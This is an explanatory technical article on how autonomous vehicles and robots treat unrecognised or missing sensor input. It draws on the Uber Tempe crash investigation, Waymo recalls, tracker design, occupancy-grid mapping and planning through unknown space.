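# How autonomous systems behave when sensor input is unrecognised or missing

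## What are defaults and fallbacks, and when do they take over?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each movement. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones, spacecraft, automatic trains and some medical devices, such as insulin pumps that set their own dose. Sooner or later, all of them receive sensor data they cannot interpret, or no data at all. The machine still acts when this happens, whether a car brakes or keeps its speed while its camera provides no usable image.

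Default categories and fallbacks determine how a system responds to unrecognised or missing input. A default category is the class or value that the system assigns to an input it cannot interpret, such as "other", "free" or "obstacle". A fallback is the action it takes or the mode it enters when it cannot operate normally, such as slowing down, stopping, switching to a second sensor or calling a human. Engineers choose and document some of these. Others are by-products of how someone wrote the code, and they can go unnoticed until an unusual input arrives.

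A delivery robot on a pavement, for example, might detect a dark patch two metres ahead. The patch could be the shadow of a parked van, a puddle, or a hole where a repair crew has lifted a cover.

### From sensor to action

A chain of processing steps connects the patch to the robot's wheels. Sensing turns light, laser pulses or radio echoes into numbers. Detection uses those numbers to separate an object from its background, and classification labels the object. Tracking links it to detections from a moment earlier to estimate its speed and heading. Prediction extends that motion a few seconds into the future. Planning picks a path and a speed for the robot, and control converts them into commands to the motors and brakes.

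Designs divide the work differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, groups it into three modules (perception, planning and control) and counts prediction as part of planning. It also notes that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. This makes defaults important, because later modules, including the one that controls the brakes, treat an earlier guess as fact.

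Gaps can occur at any step. In sensing, the causes are often physical. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists damaged camera pixels, lasers that lose power, fog that scatters light, and sensors that have drifted out of alignment. Detection can miss an object even when the sensor works. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites a paper on improved pedestrian detection whose first figure shows a half-hidden pedestrian that the improved software missed. Classification has a gap for anything that is not on the system's list of classes.

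The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the software of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software ignored an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. If an object's class kept switching between two labels, the software had no history from which to predict the object's path after each switch.

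Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, attributed two collisions to a prediction error in a recall notice it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*; Waymo, 2024). The software could wrongly predict the path of a towed vehicle that sat at a persistent angle to the truck pulling it and did not follow in its track. Waymo began sending out a fix in December 2023.

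The gap can also lie in planning, after the system has perceived the hazard correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and then drove on at reduced speed. The resulting recall covers up to 3,791 driving systems (NHTSA, 2026).

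Control, the last step, can deviate from a good plan. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software module by module, scores control by the distance between the planned movement and the vehicle's actual movement.

In several of these cases, nothing had broken. The car safety standard ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, uses the term "functional insufficiency" for a limitation built into a function that particular circumstances expose. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study of disengagements, which are occasions in supervised test drives when the automation gave up control or the driver took it back. The study attributed 14 per cent of disengagements to faults and 69 per cent to functional insufficiencies. The figures do not apply to crashes, because disengagements are not accidents, but they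 suggest that looking only for broken parts would miss most of the problems.

### Five kinds of bad input

Unrecognised input is intact sensor data that matches none of the system's categories. A sofa lying across a traffic lane reflects plenty of laser light, but the Uber software had only three specific categories (vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist), with "other" as the fallback.

Input is missing when it does not arrive, arrives too late to use, or carries no information. For example, a loose cable can stop data arriving from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Software has to check for missing data, because its absence doesn't trigger a response by itself. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a safety architecture for a full-size driverless racing car in which programs send out a regular "heartbeat" signal, so that a monitor can treat a gap as a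 failure. A camera that delivers black frames on schedule would pass that test, and HALO has separate checks on the health of the data.

Fog degrades lidar input by scattering the pulses, so fewer useful echoes return and a distant pedestrian is reduced to a handful of points. The usual remedy is to combine several sensors, but Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, reports that adding a corrupted sensor can leave a system worse off than one good sensor alone. Sensor failures and calibration drift lower leading methods' results by 5 to 16 percentage points on a standard score for labelling a scene.

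Stale input describes an earlier moment, but the system uses it as if it were current. (Late data that the system discards count as missing instead.) The clearest documented case involves an old command rather than old sensor data, but the mechanism is the same. On 6 April 2022 a TuSimple truck near Tucson veered left on the highway and scraped a concrete barrier before the safety driver regained control. According to an internal company report, described by the *Wall Street Journal* and relayed in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), the truck had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph a truck covers about 2.7 miles in that time. TuSimple blamed human error, because someone in the cab had engaged the system without rebooting it properly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that this was misleading,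 since a truck should not respond to commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old. The researchers seem to be right, because a rule that rejects old commands would have worked whatever the person in the cab did.

Inputs are contradictory when they cannot all be right. For example, a radar echo that bounces off a wall can produce a "ghost" car on an open road while the camera shows nothing there. Comparing the two reveals the disagreement but not which one is wrong, since, as Hanselaar and colleagues note, neither measures the truth directly. The designer therefore needs a default rule for when they disagree. A single object can also produce contradictory input, as the pickup on tow did by pointing one way and moving another.

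The dark patch the robot sees could fall under any of these headings. The camera image may be sharp but fit no known class. If the patch is still water, it can reflect the laser beam away so that no echo returns. Drizzle on the lens may blur the patch's edge. A map from last week may show unbroken paving there. Or the camera may detect a dark area where the laser detects a flat surface, which would make a shadow more likely.

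### The label and the action

A default category is an entry in the system's model of the world, while a fallback is an action the machine takes. They are easy to confuse because the category often determines the fallback. The robot's planner works only from the label given to the patch, and each label has an assigned action.

| Category given to the patch | Action that follows | Result if the patch is something else |
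|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Drive on at normal speed | The robot falls into the hole |
| Puddle | Slow down and roll through | The robot falls in more slowly, or loses a few seconds to a shadow |
| Hole | Stop, or steer round | A needless detour, perhaps off the kerb |
| Unknown | Whatever the designers tied to "unknown": stop, creep forward, call a human | Depends entirely on that rule |
| Free (no object detected) | Drive on at normal speed | The robot falls in, and the log contains no object |

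A fall into the hole is a missed hazard, meaning the system does not react to a real danger, and the needless detour is a false alarm.

Uber's software had such a rule for objects it classified as "other". The NTSB explains that the software presumed no direction of travel for these objects and assumed they would stay where they were. They counted as possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path. The rule therefore also determined how the car would respond to an unknown object moving towards its lane, without anyone having to decide that case separately.

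Waymo's flooded road is the counterexample, because the label was about right but the action paired with it was wrong. A better classifier would not have kept the car out of the water, so the choice of label and the choice of action need to be examined separately.

Defaults and fallbacks also take over at different times. A default category can apply in every processing cycle, many times a second, without raising an alert. A fallback needs a trigger, and a common one is reaching the edge of the operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light) in which a system is designed to work. Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of pre-mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, without heavy rain, snowfall or accumulated snow. The software would not engage off the mapped route, but the human operator was responsible for keeping out of bad weather. Waymo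 responded to the flood on the same day by narrowing its domain, adding restrictions at times and places where fast roads were likely to flood.

The response to a trigger depends on how much warning is available. When an Uber test car neared the end of its mapped area, the system sounded an alert. If the operator did not respond, it sounded another and began to slow the car. After a sudden sensor error or system fault, the system alerted the operator as it disengaged. HALO has a wider range of responses. It can switch to a more reliable data source, block an unsafe action, or stop the racing car.

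A wrong default category can keep any of these fallbacks from starting. If the robot's software labels the hole "shadow", every later step treats it as an ordinary object. No limit is crossed and no heartbeat signal stops, so nothing triggers the fallback that would have saved the robot.

### Defaults that nobody wrote down

Uber's rule for objects classified as "other" was an explicit default. It was part of the design, so a reviewer could have read and disputed it. Implicit defaults are harder to find because they are undocumented.

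The most widespread default is in classifiers with a fixed list of classes that does not include "none of these". The classifier gives each class a score, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one, and the software reports the class with the highest score. Suppose the robot's classifier has only the classes shadow, puddle and hole, and scores the patch at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The planner receives only "shadow", without the 0.2 score for a hole. A fallen black umbrella would also be labelled as one of the three. The scores offer limited protection because, as Mohan notes, models often produce overconfident answers when evidence is unfamiliar or incomplete.

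Two obvious repairs are to add an explicit "unknown" category and to pass the uncertainty to the planner along with the label. Mohan's own work tests the first on objects held back from training, so that the method cannot learn them in advance. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two driving pipelines that carried different amounts of uncertainty from perception into planning. The one that carried more coped better with complex simulated traffic. Both repairs still need a default, because someone has to decide what the planner does with "unknown" or with a 0.2 score for a hole.

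Defaults can also come from initial values. Programmers commonly set a variable to zero before the first measurement arrives. If the variable holds the distance to the nearest obstacle, zero keeps the robot still until it has real data. If it holds the speed of a newly detected cyclist, zero makes the system treat the cyclist as stationary, which is dangerous if the cyclist is moving. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the line of code alone whether the initial value is safe.

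A detector typically gives the planner a list of objects, and the planner treats an empty list as a clear road. But the list may also be empty because the detector has crashed or the sensor is covered in mud. The planner cannot distinguish these cases unless the list comes with a time stamp and a status message. Proofs of safe planning do not solve this problem because, as Hanselaar and colleagues point out, even a certifiably safe path is safe only with respect to the objects that the system has observed.

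### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers classify fallbacks by how much of the machine's function they preserve. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves into a harmless state, as the robot does when it loses its camera and stops on the pavement. A fail-operational system keeps working after the failure. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reserves "fail-operational" for systems that keep at least their normal performance, and calls a system "fail-degraded" if it continues safely below that level, like a car that drives home at reduced speed.

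One example is an electronic steering system with two motors. If one motor develops a fault, stops steering and does not resist the other, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the required force, and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of the force but enough to drive safely. The label therefore depends on whether one draws the system's boundary around the single motor or around the whole steering system.

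Other publications use these terms more loosely. Stolte and colleagues found some in which "fail-operational" means only that a vehicle keeps enough function to reach a safe stop. They also found standards that disagree on whether the minimal risk condition is safe. This condition is the stable stopped state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot finish a trip. Each label holds only for stated combinations of faults, so a single combination the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system.

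All of these terms describe what happens after a fault, and their definitions are based on the assumption that the specification was adequate. A robot with a spare for every motor and sensor could be fail-operational for every fault on its designers' list and still drive into the hole, because a classifier that picks "shadow" from a list of three labels is working as designed.

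## What does a system do with an object it cannot classify?

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with a human operator at the wheel, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

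Uber changed the software before it resumed road tests in December 2018, so the crash does not show how current cars drive. It is still worth studying because the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the system's label and predicted path for the pedestrian at each step, which is more detail than Waymo's recall notices contain.

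### The last six seconds in Tempe

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a "goal" that came with its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, which is why its path is static in the timeline below. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could project a path across the road from their measured speed as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed.

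| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
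| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Unchanged; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Unchanged; operator takes the wheel |

Near the end, the vehicle began slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, not in response to the woman.

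The radar estimated her speed when it first detected her. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, however, the software treated her as a new object with no history and no measurable velocity. From then on, it made one of two kinds of prediction. If it classified her as "other", or had just changed her classification, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If it had classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build a little history, it predicted that she would travel up the left lane alongside the car. Neither prediction included any sideways movement, so the software was wrong however often it switched between them.

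At 1.5 seconds, the assumption that the woman was stationary caused another error. She was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round her to the right. The car was heading north and she was walking east, so the plan sent the car to the side she was walking towards. The plan stopped being feasible 0.3 seconds later, and the software did not register an emergency until then.

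Uber had reason to expect pedestrians like her. Its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks, and the company trained operators for such encounters.

### The one-second pause before braking

Uber's system was designed to withhold braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During this "action suppression", the system checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or a change in deceleration (jerk) faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. Under the jerk limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to full permitted force.

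Afterwards, if braking within the limits could still prevent the crash, the car braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber told investigators that it added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The concern had some basis, since 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. However, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* does not say whether needless braking caused any of them. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be reasonable in a system under development, but objected that Uber had left too few other safeguards against a mistake. The company had also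 switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other.

A rough calculation suggests that the failure to predict her path correctly mattered more than the pause. The car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once under the 5 m/s³ limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, instead of the actual 39. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, with the same maximum braking force, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. (Both figures ignore any delay in the brakes.) Stopping completely within the original limits took about 42 metres, so the car needed to start braking no later than a little over two seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking her for more than three seconds, and a correct prediction at any time in that period would have allowed it to stop.

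Uber shortened the pause in stages and then removed it. The revised software brakes hard even when it can only reduce the force of a crash, keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, and can infer that a pedestrian intends to cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the result is little evidence of how the software would perform in 45 mph traffic.

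Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and because it had changed many things at once, the result does not show which repair made the difference.

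The NTSB named as the probable cause the operator's distraction by a video she was streaming on her phone. TTNews (2019) reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called her conduct and the system's "symptoms of a deeper problem", the company's ineffective safety culture.

### Defaults about harm

A planner must determine whether hitting an object matters, as well as where the object is and where it is going. A car that braked for every drifting leaf would be unusable, so designers add another default, a rule for which objects the car may drive through.

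Waymo discovered an error in its rule on 21 May 2024, when an empty car pulled over at low speed in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
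- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have reacted to and avoided.

The notice does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. Only the second condition is an error in assessing the pole, while the other three are the absence of anything that would have hidden that error. Where the map had a hard edge or a wall stood close by, the car kept clear of the pole even if the score was wrong. Cars with the wrong score could therefore pass many poles without incident, and a test route lined with kerbs would not have exposed the fault.

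Waymo updated the software in all affected cars between 29 May and 3 June, and by 6 June they were all using a map with the missing edges added. The software change matters more, because the map only helps with poles that somebody has mapped.

Waymo's cars had a longer series of collisions with gates and chains. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation that cited seven events between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected these objects or responded to them once detected. That wording does not show how many times a car failed to detect a chain and how many times it detected one but failed to avoid it. Waymo says that its release of 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced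 the likelihood" of such collisions. The last reported collision happened while the release was still reaching the fleet.

Later Waymo recalls have had more to do with understanding a scene than with identifying an object. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a recall of all 4,488 vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

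### Does the system need to know what the thing is?

Engineers on the System Safety mailing list began arguing about the Tempe crash in November 2019, after the press covered the investigators' findings. Kevin Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, said he had never understood the preoccupation with classification. He saw only two classes for now, things that pose a collision hazard and things that a car is allowed to hit, such as snow or plastic bags.

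Hugues Bonnin, who posted as Ug Free (2019), replied two days later that a system must classify an object to predict its next move correctly, and that the problem would be much easier if nothing moved.

Peter Bishop (2019), chief scientist at the consultancy Adelard, replied the next day that he shared Driscoll's doubts, and he set out a simple procedure. Infrared detects a warm object and radar measures its distance. If the object is close enough to matter for braking, the system keeps extrapolating the object's position from its current speed and reacts if a collision is possible. The system treats cold objects similarly, but ignores those standing still outside the planned path. Bishop wanted no machine learning in this layer because classification is hard to get right every time and mistakes can be fatal.

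The Tempe timeline supports Driscoll and Bishop. The software inferred the wrong goals from its labels, and when it changed the labels, it discarded the evidence that could have corrected those goals. If the woman walked at a roughly steady pace, a straight line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane, however the software labelled her. Uber's software could make this kind of projection, but did so only for objects it consistently labelled as pedestrians.

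Bonnin's argument is convincing in situations that did not arise in Tempe. A child and a litter bin at the kerb both have a speed of zero, so extrapolation predicts that both will stay put. Only a label gives the car a reason to slow down for the child. Labels can also prevent false alarms. Under Bishop's rule, a person walking briskly towards a kerb is on a collision course, although most people stop at the kerb.

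Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the crash with a standard Volvo XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car's emergency braking either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably before it hit. This shows that a simpler system could have helped. It doesn't show that a car can do without classifying objects, because Volvo's system also recognises pedestrians and cyclists.

Driscoll's two classes still require a system to classify objects by whether a car may hit them, and Waymo's system got this wrong for a utility pole in Phoenix. Driscoll recognised the problem and doubted that a car could soon tell a streak of blown snow from a hard-packed drift in time. The more defensible position is that a system should be able to avoid an object without knowing its name, and should use the name to refine its prediction when it has one. Uber's revised software does this by combining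 the goals attached to a label with all the object's previous positions.

### Keeping a track when the label changes

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates between prediction and correction. For each object, it stores a position *p*, a velocity *v* and an estimate of how uncertain both are. When the next measurement is due, after a time Δ*t*, the filter predicts the position *p* + *v*Δ*t* and increases the uncertainty. The tracker then searches for a detection within a "gate", a region around the predicted position whose size usually depends on that uncertainty. If it finds one, the filter corrects the position and velocity using a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement.

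None of these steps requires a label. A tracker can store the label as a property of the track, revise it as evidence comes in, and keep the velocity when the label changes. Uber's original design in effect made the label part of the object's identity.

Most trackers use labels because they make tracking more accurate. Unlike a lorry, a pedestrian can turn on the spot, so the filter should allow for more sudden movement when tracking a pedestrian. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) gives each class its own settings for this and for measurement error. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, the change substantially reduced identity switches, in which a tracker confuses one object with another or starts counting a known object as new. The paper also reports that standard filters are severely overconfident, meaning that the real errors are much larger than the filter's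 estimate of them. An overconfident filter sets too small a gate, so the next detection may fall outside it and the track may lose its history even when the label is stable.

*Easy-Poly* (Zhang and Lin, 2025) uses an object's class in deciding which detection belongs to which track. This helps in a crowd, where a cyclist passes close to a pedestrian, but it becomes dangerous if a class mismatch rules out a pairing instead of only counting against it.

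In the open-source driving software Autoware, a change of label can still veto a match between an object and its track. According to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, the tracker runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model side by side, so an object can switch between those labels without losing its track. This directly addresses part of the Tempe problem. But the default table of permitted matches has three separate blocks, which appear to be unknown objects, cars and larger vehicles, and pedestrians and two-wheelers. Every label change in Tempe, between vehicle, other and bicycle, would have crossed between blocks. A track lasts for one second by default, which might bridge a brief flicker in the label but not a longer change.

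Appearance is less important for tracking an object than one might expect. *Delving into Dynamic Scene Cue-Consistency for Robust 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) reports a score of 70.3 per cent on nuScenes for a method that uses no appearance features, 0.7 points above the best method that uses them. The score, AMOTA, combines missed objects, false detections and identity switches. The test covered seven familiar categories, though, and an object that the detector misses never reaches the tracker.

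### Detecting obstacles without naming them

The oldest way to detect objects that a system cannot classify uses the shape of the lidar data. Software estimates the ground surface, removes the laser points that lie on it and groups the remaining points that are close together. Any group that rises far enough above the ground counts as an obstacle, so a sofa, a fallen tree and a woman with a bicycle all count without the software needing a list of classes.

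Systems are most likely to miss small and thin objects. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them at 30 metres is about 21 centimetres. A chain a few centimetres thick can hang in that gap and return no light, and if one beam does hit it, software may discard the few resulting points as noise. Low objects can also be missed, because a height threshold that removes bumps in the road also removes a brick. *LOGOS* (2026) uses an elevation model made from lidar alone to detect tiny obstacles.

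Lowering the detection thresholds catches more chains, but it also causes the system to treat spray, exhaust and drifting bags as obstacles. Detection by shape can establish that an object is present, but not whether it is harmful.

A second approach trains a classifier to mark laser points that don't belong to any class it has learned. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, considers lidar promising because it records shape in fine detail and copes with changing light. There is little evidence so far. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the field as relatively underexplored and notes that researchers usually reuse existing driving data, with rare or excluded classes standing in for unknown objects. One earlier method created stand-ins by enlarging or shrinking ordinary objects. A shrunken car is very different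 from a ladder on the motorway, so good results with such stand-ins may not carry over to real unknown objects. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) continues this work, which depends on scores of unfamiliarity that have their own problems.

A system that predicts occupancy uses a neural network to divide the space around the car into cells and estimate the probability that each one is filled, both now and at several moments over the next few seconds, without identifying objects. The planner stays out of cells whose probability exceeds a threshold. Some versions also estimate a velocity for each cell, often called flow. Ideally, the woman in Tempe would have appeared as a patch of filled cells moving to the right, with no label that could keep changing. But the network still learns from recorded driving, and it can mark cells as free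 when they contain a shape unlike anything in the recordings. This is a reason to keep a purely geometric check alongside the network.

### Predicting where an unknown object will go

Once a tracker has estimated an object's position *p* and velocity *v*, the simplest forecast assumes that the velocity stays constant and places the object at *p* + *vt* after *t* seconds. This method requires no label, but any error in the velocity makes the predicted position less accurate over time. If the estimate of a pedestrian's sideways speed is wrong by 0.3 m/s, the forecast is out by 1.2 metres after four seconds, which can be enough to confuse a collision with a near miss. A planner therefore has to treat the forecast as a region that widens with time. The forecast becomes more precise as the object comes closer.

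Autoware combines such forecasts with labels, according to its documentation. Its *map_based_prediction* module requires a label as input. It predicts that a car will follow the road, or move in a straight line if it is off the road or moving against the lane's direction. For a person, it predicts a straight path, and near crosswalks it adds paths to the other side. It would predict a straight path across the road for a person crossing mid-block, as in Tempe, provided that they were labelled "person".

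How Autoware handles unknown objects depends on its settings. A separate module, which uses a learned model, publishes forecasts only for objects whose labels are on a configurable list. "Unknown" is itself a label, so if an engineer lists only vehicles and pedestrians, the module publishes no forecasts for unidentified objects. The tracker also has a setting for unknown objects. By default, Autoware estimates their velocity but does not pass it on to later modules.

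The velocity is probably withheld because it can be wrong. As a car drives past a hedge, the visible part of the hedge changes, and the centre of the cluster of laser points shifts as if the hedge were moving. If the planner received that false velocity, the car would brake unnecessarily. But a planner that receives no velocity for an unknown object may well treat it as stationary, as Uber's software did with the woman in Tempe whenever it labelled her "other".

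## How does a vehicle treat ground it cannot see or interpret?

A planner needs data on which ground is clear as well as on where the objects are. Some of the ground ahead is always out of view, because it lies behind a parked van, over the crest of a hill or beyond the range of the sensors. Other ground is visible but hard to interpret, such as water of unknown depth. A vehicle needs a default way to treat both, and in many robots that default depends on a few numbers in a map.

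### How a map records unseen ground

Many robots keep an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into cells and marks each one free, occupied or unknown. Each cell stores the probability that it is occupied, which usually starts at 0.5 because there is no evidence either way yet.

Laser readings then move the value up or down. If a beam bounces off a wall four metres away, the software records a hit in the cell where the beam ended and a miss in every cell it crossed on the way. Under Bayes' rule, each reading multiplies the odds that the cell is occupied, *p*/(1 − *p*), by a factor. The factor is the probability of getting that reading if the cell is occupied, divided by its probability if the cell is free. Software usually stores the logarithm of the odds,

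*l* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

because it can then add a fixed amount for each reading instead of multiplying. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*)) turns the result back into a probability. If a hit adds 0.85 and a miss subtracts 0.4, a cell can take these values:

| Readings so far | Log-odds | Probability of being occupied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One miss | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Two misses | −0.8 | 0.31 |
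| One hit | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Two hits and four misses | 0.1 | 0.52 |

Suppose the planner's threshold is 0.5, which is also the probability assigned to an unobserved cell. If the code blocks only cells with a probability greater than 0.5, it lets the robot drive over any ground it has never seen. If the code also blocks cells at exactly 0.5, it keeps the robot off all of that ground. The two versions differ by one character and treat almost every observed cell the same way, so a test in a fully mapped room would probably not reveal which one is running.

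Two thresholds remove the tie. If the software calls a cell free below 0.35 and occupied above 0.65, one hit is enough to mark it as occupied and two misses to mark it as free, while a cell with no readings stays unknown. A cell with two hits and four misses also ends up unknown, but in that case the readings conflict, perhaps because of a swaying branch. Software that needs to distinguish conflicting readings from missing ones has to store extra data, such as the number of readings or the time of the last one.

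The addition also assumes that the readings are independent, which they often aren't. A parked robot that takes ten scans in a second makes much the same measurement ten times, so if the first reading is misleading, the other nine are too. Yet ten misses lower a cell's probability to 0.02. Many mapping programs therefore limit the log-odds. With a lower limit of −2, three hits bring a cell back above 0.5 when someone steps into it, whereas a cell with a hundred misses and no limit would need 48.

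### The settings in ROS 2

In Nav2, the navigation software for the open-source robot framework ROS 2, settings determine how a robot treats unknown ground. The `track_unknown_space` setting controls whether the software can mark map cells as unknown. When it is off, the software marks unobserved cells as free. The route planner's `allow_unknown` setting controls whether a route may cross cells marked unknown.

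| `track_unknown_space` | `allow_unknown` | Treatment of unobserved ground |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Drivable, because the map marks it as free |
| Off | On | Drivable, because the map marks it as free |
| On | On | Drivable, although the map marks it as unknown |
| On | Off | Blocked |

Only one of the four combinations keeps the robot off ground it has not observed. If an engineer turns off `allow_unknown` and leaves the other setting off, the planner never receives any unknown cells, so the robot can still cross unobserved ground, although the engineer might reasonably expect it to avoid those areas. Nav2 also keeps one map for the whole route and another for the robot's immediate surroundings, each with its own settings. If a configuration file omits a setting, the software uses that release's default, so the robot may treat unknown ground in a way that nobody on the team chose.

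A third setting, `inf_is_valid`, covers laser beams that produce no echo, which many lidars report as an infinite distance. If the setting is on, the software assumes the beam travelled nearly to the end of its range and records misses along the way. If it is off, the software discards the reading and leaves the cells unchanged.

Discarding beams that return no echo and counting them as misses can both cause errors. If the robot discards them in a large empty hall, a crate that someone has carried away can stay on the map because no echo from behind it clears the cells, and the robot keeps steering around the empty spot. But a beam may also fail to return because a matt black surface absorbed it or a polished one reflected it elsewhere. Counting those beams as misses treats missing input as evidence of free space. It is safer to let a beam clear cells only when it produces an echo, and to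 use another sensor to remove crates that are no longer there from the map.

### Three policies for planning through the unknown

The most optimistic policy treats every unobserved cell as free. D* Lite, a route-planning algorithm that Sven Koenig and Maxim Likhachev published in 2002, is a common way to apply this policy. The robot plans the shortest route to its goal across known and unknown cells, sets off, and replans when its sensors find an obstacle on the route. D* Lite makes replanning fast by repairing the affected parts of the old plan instead of searching the whole map again.

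Under this free-space assumption, a robot that can always retrace its steps will eventually reach the goal if any route exists. Each time a plan fails, at least one cell changes from assumed free to blocked, and because a map has a finite number of cells, plans can fail only a finite number of times. However, the robot may drive further than necessary. A robot that can see five metres might drive 15 metres into a 20-metre dead end before it detects the far wall, and then drive 15 metres back.

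However, the argument relies on the sensors detecting each obstacle before the robot reaches it, so that a wrong guess only delays the robot. A wrong guess can wreck the robot if it is moving too fast to stop or if the hazard is a hole that its laser cannot detect.

Treating unknown cells as blocked avoids that risk, provided the cells marked free really are free, but it also makes many goals unreachable. A robot that has just started up in an unmapped building is surrounded by unknown cells, so its planner finds no route to a goal in the next room. The usual remedy is to send the robot to the edge of the known area, scan from there, and extend the map. This works for a warehouse robot with time to spare, but a fast drone would keep slowing down near the edge of the known area, even though that edge moves outward as the drone approaches.

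FASTER, a planner that Jesus Tordesillas and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, plans paths through unknown space but only lets the vehicle enter space it has already observed to be free. In each planning cycle, it computes a fast path towards the goal that may cross unknown space. It then picks a point on that path within known-free space and computes a second path from there that stops the vehicle without leaving known-free space. The vehicle follows the fast path only as far as that point. If the planner finds a new pair of paths before the vehicle gets there, the vehicle switches to them; otherwise, it takes the stopping path it already has.

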